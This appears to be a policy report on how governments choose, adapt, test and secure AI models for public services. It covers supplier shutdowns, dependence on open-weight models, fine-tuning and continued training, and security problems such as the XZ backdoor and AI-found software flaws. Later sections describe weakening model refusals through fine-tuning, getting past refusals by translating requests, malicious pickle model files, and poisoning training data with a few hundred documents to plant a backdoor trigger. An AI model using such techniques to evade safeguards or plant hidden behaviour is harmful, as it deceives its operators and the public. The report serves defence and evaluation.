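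Accounts differ on how much harm the shutdown did. Forrester considers serious disruption unlikely because most companies hadn't yet built the models into their products. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reports that many startups had. The models had been out for only three days. Some startups move that fast, but Forrester's view is more plausible for large organisations. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so a ministry using one of those lost nothing. A shutdown a year after release, when a public service depended on the model, would do much more damage.

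Buyers kept using American suppliers after the shutdown. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's share of businesses grew more than any other supplier's in July, reaching 43.5 percent. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, but some of that growth may have come before the shutdown. Ramp's figures also describe American businesses, which have less to fear from a US export rule than a ministry in another country does.

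Graylin and Rosenwasser present two model releases abroad as responses to the shutdown. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a free licence the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. The timing and marketing may have been responses to the shutdown, but developers are unlikely to have built either model in two days.

The effect on governments is clearer. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to join a US-led supply chain alliance, his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he didn't get one, even informally. Switching to another American company may not help much. After the shutdown, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence, but by the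 end of June OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request.

Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are exaggerated. He argues that the order was a hasty reaction to a security report, and that Washington has better ways to pressure allies than shutting down its most profitable companies. He may be right about the motive, but a ministry whose service stops working has the same problem whether the cause was coercion or panic, and panic may be harder to predict.

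Forrester warns against simply moving to a European or Chinese supplier, because that supplier's government could also cut off access. It recommends designing systems that can switch between models, and testing a fallback before it is needed. An open-weight model is a good fallback because no one can withdraw a copy the agency has downloaded. The agency doesn't have to run it all the time. At the October price, four H100s cost about $263 a day, so renting them for a 19-day gap like this one would cost about $5,000. The agency would have to arrange the machines in advance, since other customers may want them in the same week, and its staff would need to practise the switch.

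### Whether free weights create dependence

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (September 2026), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues that downloading a model removes one kind of dependence but may leave others. She compares Chinese open-weight models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries. In 2006, for example, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network. Ethiopia got the network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the country lost bargaining power, and later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and another Chinese company, Huawei, to regain some of it.

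With AI, the weights are free, but a country also needs the things around them:

- **Chips.** DeepSeek designed the data format of a 2025 model for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of its release. If the most popular models run best on Chinese chips, users have a reason to buy them.
- **Cloud services.** Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.
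- **Skills.** Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar programmes, and in both cases people learn to work with the sponsor's products.
- **The next release.** A country can keep the model it has, but it still relies on the developer for a better one.

Sharma's main example is Malaysia, which in 2025 announced what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day. The episode is good evidence that Chinese companies offer models and chips together. It doesn't show that Malaysia became dependent on them, and Sharma acknowledges that the government backed down under US pressure.

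Sharma accepts much of the counterargument that a country can keep the weights and change its base model later. She calls today's dependence "shallow" and notes that engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days. She also reports that the leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. For example, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on Llama, and Singapore's SEA-LION has used Qwen (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

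Developers in the region build on a mix of base models, which is good evidence that they can work with several model families. Replacing the model in a running service is harder, but Thomson Reuters and Harvey have both done it, moving work from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones.

How much work it takes to switch models depends on what the agency has kept. If it fine-tunes Qwen to write in a local language, the changes are in Qwen's weights and it can't transfer them to Llama. It can reuse the training examples and test questions if the contractor handed them over. It will still have to repeat the training and check every part of the service that relied on the old model's behaviour, such as how it formats answers.

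Sharma's points about chips and skills are mostly warnings about the future. She worries that adapted models, software tools and trained engineers will build up around Chinese models faster than countries can switch to alternatives. That could happen, but she offers more evidence of Chinese companies' plans than of countries that tried to switch and couldn't.

Agencies that use an open-weight model through a hosting company may face higher prices if the developer charges the host and the host passes on the cost. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites. An agency that runs the model itself is less exposed to such charges, but should still read the licence.

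A country that adopts an open-weight model still relies on the developer to publish the next version, and this is the hardest problem to escape. How much it matters depends on the task. A model that sorts letters can do the same job for years, but one that defends a network will fall behind attackers who use newer models. The country can switch to another developer only if others keep publishing competitive models.

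The same reasoning applies to American suppliers. Sharma notes that African AI projects rely heavily on US cloud services, and that Nvidia's deals to help governments build "sovereign" AI can make them dependent on Nvidia.

### Which base models national projects use

Most national projects that build on an existing model have chosen an American one. Chavez helped to compile the Sovereign AI Index for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. As of January 2026 it listed 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which were developing language models. Forty of the 50 disclosed their method. Seventeen were training a model from scratch, 19 were adapting an existing one, and four were doing both. The 23 projects that used existing models named 36 bases in total, because some used several:

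| Model family | Developer | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper, for speech recognition | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT are based on Llama, while Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM used models from Mistral. Use of Qwen, a Chinese model family, was growing fastest. Only one project had used it before 2025, but four more did that year, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. Chavez estimates that if that pace continues, Chinese models could be the basis of about a quarter of new national projects by the end of 2027.

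These figures temper Sharma's warning, because at the start of 2026 national projects depended much more on Meta than on any Chinese company. The balance may have shifted since, because Chinese companies released the most capable open-weight model in almost every month of 2026, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Nolan cites.

Both Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of publishing fewer open models. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Tests run before Meta added safeguards had found high-risk biological and chemical capabilities. Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen, and China is reportedly considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights. But in August, Nolan named Meta among the American companies that had recently released notable open models.

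If these developers stopped publishing, existing national models would keep working, and their owners could go on fine-tuning them and running them on new machines. But they would lose the cheap improvement of moving to a better base model every year or so. The gap between their models and the best closed ones would probably widen, and more owners would have to choose between an ageing model and a foreign service that someone else can switch off.

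They could move to another open family, such as Gemma or Mistral, though that would concentrate dependence on fewer developers. After PLLuM in February 2025, no new national model project that year used Mistral as its base, although Morocco has since agreed to develop models with the company.

Countries could also train models from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus and Spain with ALIA. This is expensive, and the Stanford memo found that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Countries without the money could instead adapt a published model. Of the 50 language projects in the index, 37 already publish their weights in some form and six more plan to. Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea among the countries trying to build models from scratch that can compete with the best. If even one or two succeed and keep publishing their weights, smaller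 countries would have a base model that doesn't depend on Meta or Alibaba.

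## Adapting a model to a country's languages and services

Once the child benefit agency has chosen a base model (the existing model it will adapt), it still needs answers that follow the current rules, sometimes in a language the model handles badly. From least to most expensive, it can supply documents with each question, fine-tune the model on examples, continue the model's training on local text, or train a new model from scratch. A single agency can afford the first two. The last two make more sense for a country or a group of countries that will share the result. Every method that changes the weights can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

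### Supplying documents with each question

This method requires the agency's rules and guidance in digital form. Software cuts them into passages, and a small search model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a parent asks a question, the search model turns it into a list too, and the software adds the passages with the closest lists to the prompt. The language model then answers from that text. Its weights stay the same, so when the benefit rate changes, a clerk only has to replace a document.

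Giving the model passages found by a search is the best first step for information that changes often or needs a source. It works only if the model already reads and writes the language well and the search finds the right passage.

Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* compares two versions of ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions using the city of Zurich's website. One version uses Apertus 1.5, Switzerland's public model, and the other uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. On real questions from July and August 2026, an automatic scoring system rated 59 percent of Apertus's answers as good, compared with 87 percent of Luna's. The previous version of Apertus scored 40 percent.

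The language models explain only part of the gap. The two versions also use different search models, and Liip gives Apertus half as much retrieved text because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's. When a tester asked in German how old Zurich is, the Apertus version's answer got the top score of 6. Its answer to the same question in English scored 2, probably because the search model was poor at matching an English question to mostly German documents. An agency that serves people in several languages should therefore test the search in each one.

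### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands of sample requests, each paired with the answer the agency wants, such as a letter corrected by an experienced clerk. Training changes the model's weights so that it writes similar answers without long instructions. Fine-tuning is worth doing when the agency needs a consistent format, tone or official vocabulary. It is a poor way to add facts such as benefit rates, because the old rate stays in the weights after the law changes.

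Translation is a good use for an adapted model. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version of Apertus for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages and has to keep them confidential.

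Agencies can cut the cost with low-rank fine-tuning. A language model contains many weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. The low-rank method leaves each original matrix *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W* becomes *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, but the agency trains only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many.

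This saves a lot of memory, because training software stores several extra values for every number it adjusts. The agency can also keep one copy of the base model and a small pair of matrices for each service, such as letters or translation. However, *BA* can only change the matrix's output by mixing 16 patterns, the columns of *B*. That is usually enough for a new format or tone, but often too little for a language the model barely knows.

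### Continued training on local text

To make a model better at a language, developers can continue its pretraining on billions of tokens of text in that language. They usually mix in English, code and mathematics so that the model doesn't lose its other skills. This is worth doing when the base model writes the language badly, enough good text exists and many organisations will use the result.

AI Singapore, a national programme, has adapted models to Southeast Asian languages since its early SEA-LION releases. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest family, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger of its two models has 120 billion weights and was trained on a further 33.5 billion tokens, including questions and answers in local languages, reasoning problems, and texts paired with their English translations. In a second stage, the model wrote answers, a much larger Nemotron model assessed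 them token by token, and training moved the SEA-LION model towards the Nemotron model's choices.

The first stage took 32 H200 chips about 187 hours, and the second started with 112 chips and took 24 hours. Together they used roughly 8,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $35,000 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Staff, data collection and failed attempts probably cost far more. Earlier models needed more text. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that one SEA-LION model based on Google's Gemma was trained on about 500 billion tokens.

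After continued training, the 120-billion-parameter model's average score on tests in seven languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4. The weakest languages gained the most. Tamil rose from 22 to 56 and Burmese from 5 to 31, while Indonesian rose only from 71 to 73. This is good evidence that continued training can greatly improve performance in a language the base model barely handled, although Burmese is still far behind.

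Ukraine is adapting Gemma 3 into a national model called Syaivo ("radiance"). The mobile operator Kyivstar is building and funding it, while the digital ministry coordinates the experts and data. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that the team is collecting text from about 90 state bodies, universities, media organisations and research institutes. The state archives alone have supplied more than 10 terabytes of material, some of it still on paper. The ministry wants to use Syaivo in the Diia app and a school app, and to publish the base version and the datasets.

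The project is about a year late. Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ* reports that the first target was December 2025 and the next was the end of spring 2026. In June 2026, the team was still finishing a small model with 4 billion weights as practice for the much more expensive large one. The ministry now expects a test version by the end of December and plans to open it to users in January 2027.

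### Why some languages cost more to serve

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. Its makers choose the tokens by finding common sequences of characters in sample text. If most of the sample is English, common English words usually become single tokens, while words in Khmer or Tamil break into many tokens.

If one tokenizer splits text in a language into five times as many tokens as another does, each answer takes about five times as long to write and costs about five times as much at per-token prices. Only a fifth as much text fits into the model's input. In the earlier cost example, 100,000 answers of 500 tokens cost $174 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 2,500 tokens each, they would cost $870.

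Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. AI Singapore kept it because replacing it would have meant changing the weights that connect tokens to the rest of the model. The developers think this limited what the model could learn from the extra Tamil and Burmese text. Ukraine's team is adapting the tokenizer for Syaivo. A government can check a model for this problem in minutes by running the same official document through several tokenizers and comparing the token counts.

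### Training from scratch

Developers who train a new model choose all the data and design the tokenizer. This is worth the expense if a country can pay for new versions every year or so and either needs to know exactly what data the model learned from or has languages that no existing model covers.

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre trained the Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages copied before the owner opted out. Training used up to 4,096 chips at once.

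The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that measure, the 70-billion-weight Apertus took about 2,600 times as much computation as the first training stage of the larger SEA-LION model, which uses 12 billion weights for each token. The July 2026 update, Apertus 1.5, trained the larger Apertus model on another 2 trillion tokens and a smaller one on another 4 trillion.

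Apertus does well in languages that companies neglect. It translated between German and six varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, better than a Llama model of the same size. In October 2026, persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* reported a further clear improvement. The Romansh language organisation says its own translation system contributed to this improvement.

India's main example is Sarvam AI, which trained two models on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens, a substantial share of them in the 10 most-spoken Indian languages. It also designed a tokenizer for India's 22 officially listed languages. To test the models, it translated 110 English prompts into these languages, in both local script and Latin letters, and had Google's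 Gemini 3 choose the better of two answers. Sarvam 105B won about 90 percent of its comparisons with other models.

The company's November 2026 upgrade shows how much such results depend on the test. The original release had won nine out of ten comparisons, but 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, reports that it scored 30.1 on a different Indian-language test, on which the upgrade scored 79.1. A compressed version of the upgrade fits on one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which makes it practical for a ministry to run. The hosted price fell from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens.

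### How these models compare with the best general ones

None of the four projects has matched the best general models overall. Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), co-leader Imanol Schlag says the project aims to provide a transparent model that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' best models.

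Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which also built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, told Swissinfo that a truly open-source developer can't use some data, and that the model performs worse as a result. He chose Apertus because researchers can see what went into it.

*India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports that Sarvam's upgraded model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and costs less. The result is useful for a cheap public chatbot, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's low-cost models, so the result doesn't show how Sarvam's model compares with Google's more expensive ones. AI Singapore's technical report compares SEA-LION 4.8 only with Nemotron models of similar size. That comparison shows that adaptation worked, but a ministry choosing a model also needs to know whether a newer general model would do better without adaptation.

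Ukraine may already have that problem. In August 2026, its digital ministry launched a public ranking of models by their knowledge of Ukrainian. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) reports that Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 is among the leaders. Syaivo still uses the older Gemma 3. MamayLM, a Ukrainian model built on Gemma 3, is also near the top, so adaptation can keep an older base competitive. But Syaivo will have to beat an off-the-shelf model already good at Ukrainian. Its best chance is probably in law and history, where the state archives contain material that Google may not have.

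A government should test the newest general models before it pays for continued training, and again before it launches the adapted model. If a newer general model performs better, the team can still reuse its own datasets.

### How adaptation can weaken safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. These refusals depend on the model's weights, so further training can weaken the refusals even when the new examples are harmless. People can remove safeguards deliberately, but an agency training a model to write better letters may remove them by accident and never notice, because it tests only the letters.

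*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) provided early evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is meant only to make it more useful. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and on conversations about images. One plausible reason for the decline in safety is that nearly every example shows the model doing what the user asks, so training reinforces compliance but not refusal.

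The SEA-LION 4.8 results provide newer evidence about a different kind of adaptation. AI Singapore tested whether each model could recognise unsafe or culturally inappropriate text in local languages. It ran every test eight times and adjusted the scores for guessing. These are the results for the larger model, before and after adaptation:

| Language | All tests, before | All tests, after | Safety test, before | Safety test, after |
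|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

Overall scores rose in every language, but safety scores fell in Indonesian and Filipino. The three-point drop in Filipino could be chance. The average safety score rose from 29 to 40, mostly because of Tamil, so the average does not show either decline. In the smaller model, safety scores fell in Indonesian, Malay and Thai. The test measures whether a model recognises unsafe text, not whether it refuses to help, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

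Safety can also be uneven across languages before anyone adapts a model. In the table, Nemotron scored 55 in Indonesian but zero in Tamil and Burmese. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most safety research covers almost only English and carries over poorly to other languages. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which translating a harmful request was enough to get past a model's refusals.

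Apertus's results are more even across languages. The Swiss team tested it in 12 languages on five kinds of harmful content, with a score that counts severe failures more heavily. For crime, the larger model scored 39 in English and between 38 and 44 in the other languages (lower is better). This suggests that a gap between languages is avoidable, at least for languages as widely spoken as Arabic, Korean and Bengali. The test covers only a few of the 149 languages in which the team trained Apertus to follow instructions, and it does not include Romansh.

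A model with similar scores across languages can still be easy to misuse. The Swiss team deliberately did not train Apertus to resist determined attempts to get around its refusals, because users can undo such training in an open-weight model. The team instead relies on each operator to add filters around the model.

An agency can reduce accidental damage by including harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, in its fine-tuning examples in the languages its users speak. Sarvam AI did something similar for its models, using safety examples that covered risks specific to India. This should help, but the agency can confirm that it worked only by testing the adapted model.

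### Tests to repeat after each adaptation

The agency should run the same tests on the base model and the adapted one, with the same settings, and compare the results language by language. The tests should include:

- real questions from the agency's files, including some that the documents can't answer
- general skills that the service relies on, such as following instructions and simple arithmetic
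- harmful requests that the model should refuse, including some that only make sense locally
- harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a parent asking which medicines can poison a child

The last group matters because a model can also become too cautious. When Liip asked both versions of Apertus the same 20 questions, the newer one gave 15 good answers, up from 13, but only 17 that were at least acceptable, down from 20. Asked who the mayor was, the older version named a former mayor, while the newer one replied that its documents didn't contain the name. That is better than a wrong answer, but it still didn't tell the person who the mayor was.

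Native speakers should write the local-language questions. Ukraine's ministry set up its ranking partly because machine-translated tests had failed to reveal typical mistakes, such as phrases copied from Russian. Its tests include questions from Ukraine's school-leaving exams. People mix languages or type their own in Latin letters, so the safety questions should appear in those forms too. If another AI model marks the answers, native speakers should check a sample, since that model may also be weak in the language. A small agency may need a shared national evaluation centre for this work.

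The number of questions matters most for rare failures. If a model refuses all of *n* harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 30 requests, that upper limit is 10 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the agency would need about 300 requests in each language, all refused.

The agency should repeat the tests whenever it changes the weights, compresses the model to fit a smaller machine or replaces the search software. Some models will need retesting often. In its notes for *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative strongly advises users to download new weights every six months, because it uses new releases to act on requests to delete personal data. An agency with its own fine-tuned Apertus would have to fine-tune and test each new version.

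## Securing the code, the model files and the running service

The tests described so far measure how well the child benefit agency's adapted model answers parents, but not whether an attacker could break into the service. Besides the model, the service depends on a web server, a database and many smaller open-source components. AI models now find flaws in such code much faster than people fix them, so the agency's security depends heavily on how quickly it installs fixes. Attackers can also tamper with the language model's files or training data, or hide instructions in the documents it processes.

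### Whether published code is safer

People who favour publishing code argue that more readers will find more flaws, and that developers who can't rely on secrecy have to build systems that are safe even when attackers know how they work. Opponents argue that attackers can read the code too. An attacker needs only one flaw, and many projects have few other readers.

The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* accepts part of both arguments. Publishing code doesn't create weaknesses, but it can save attackers some time, and AI may help them save more. The guidance treats the weaknesses themselves and slow repairs as the main danger. Two well-known cases support this view.

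The first is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Java programs use Log4j to record events such as failed logins, but it also carried out certain commands it found in the recorded text. An attacker could type a specially formatted address into a login box, and Log4j would contact that address, download code and run it. The feature had been in the public code since 2013, but nobody reported the flaw to the project until Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team did in November 2021.

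A few volunteers maintained Log4j, mostly in their spare time. They released a first fix in about two weeks, then several more as people found gaps. Many organisations took far longer to install the fixes because they didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

The second case was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools found on most Linux systems, had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while he received complaints from other accounts that he was too slow. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way to run commands on affected machines through the standard remote login tool.

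Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings in March 2024, when the two compromised versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Reading the public repository would not have revealed the whole attack, because the harmful code was in files that looked like test data and a script that activated it was only in the packaged release. Still, Freund could analyse the suspect component without a supplier's permission.

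### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In early 2026, skilled people's time was still the main limit on finding flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox when it tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

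On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

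Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 91 percent were real flaws but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Fixing a flaw takes much more human work than finding it. A reviewer reproduces the problem, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first public count of this work in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

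| Open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Known to have a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers released fixes for about three. Maintainers have probably fixed more than 12 percent of the real flaws reported, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms. But they still have a backlog. In May, they took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies scanning their own code with another Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers.

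KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. This makes it a better measure of repairs than the 217 findings that Anthropic's list marks as "fixed". Critics think Anthropic has exaggerated the results, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at only 217.

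VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. This low number is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws were, because the project exists to fix them before attackers use them.

The critics have a stronger case on accuracy. Anthropic reports that 94 percent of findings were valid, but that covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The valid findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck counts 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's newer scanning service, which sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. Curl's developers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. In June the security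 expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust results without publishing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can use the fingerprint to check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details, but they can't use it to judge an unpublished flaw.

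Checking AI findings before reporting them can make them far more useful. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. A government that scans shared code should also check its findings and report them privately, with a proposed fix for each if it can.

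These flaws affect the systems discussed in earlier sections. Anthropic's list includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, the health data software, that could let someone insert database commands through a search filter. It also includes flaws in the Linux kernel and in PostgreSQL, a common database.

A published fix protects only the systems that install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Developers sometimes fix the main version of a program but forget older releases that people still use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that finding such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. This makes the update delays described earlier more dangerous, because the public fix may show attackers how to get in while a country is still merging it into its own modified code.

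### NHS England's withdrawal of its code

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, responded by telling its teams on 29 April 2026 to make their public code repositories private by 11 May. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reports that researchers with access to Mythos had warned NHS England that the model could find flaws in open-source software used across the health service. The Register's *NHS to close-source GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* quotes the instruction, which allowed a repository to stay public only for "an explicit and exceptional need". A spokesperson called the measure temporary.

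The number of repositories closed is uncertain. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) found counts ranging from nearly 200 to more than 850 by mid-May. In late November, *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported no sign that the closures were being reversed. About a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September. The missing repositories included code for vaccination services and health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code.

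The best argument for closing the repositories is that it gives NHS England time to respond to the security threat. In Digital Health's *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, Saif Abed, a health security adviser, called the closure a sensible temporary step, but he expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and money to reduce it.

Critics doubt that restricting access to the code gains much time. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, points out that others had already copied the code, and that AI tools can also examine finished programs and probe live websites (Eden (2026), in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*). OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, confirms that independent researchers had archived the affected repositories. One of the researchers who found the flaws told HSJ that restricting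 access would not improve security.

On 14 May the UK's Government Digital Service and science ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which opposes making all code private but doesn't name NHS England. It lets a team keep code private if publishing it would create a specific, credible route to harm. The team must describe the likely attacker, what publication would add and how harm could follow, and must review the decision periodically. Any team that publishes code needs a named owner, a contact for security reports and deadlines for fixing serious flaws. A team that can't meet these conditions should fix or retire the system, since hiding the code leaves the flaws in place.

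The critics have the stronger case on code that was already public. Closing it hides little from an attacker who has a copy, and it stops other health bodies from reusing the code or reporting flaws. Abed's argument is stronger for new code with a known flaw that the team is about to fix, but that justifies only a short delay in publishing the affected repository. Other British bodies have continued to publish their code. The housing ministry, for example, recently opened the code of its system for managing data on homes for Ukrainian refugees (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*).

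### How attackers can reach a model

**Harmful code in downloaded files.** A model's weights are numbers, but some of the file formats that store them can also hold instructions. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that rebuilds saved objects by following a list of steps. One of those steps can be a command to connect to an attacker's computer, which runs as soon as someone loads the model. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face.

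A newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. It removes this risk, but some models come with separate Python programs that the user must run. An agency should read those programs or choose a model that works with standard software.

**Behaviour planted in training.** Someone who can add text to a model's training data can teach it to behave normally until it sees a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random text.

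About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Using only 100 documents did not work reliably.

This is good evidence that a larger dataset doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison. It is weaker evidence about serious attacks, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and today's best models are much larger than those tested. Training a model to approve false benefit claims might take more poisoned examples, or better ones. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

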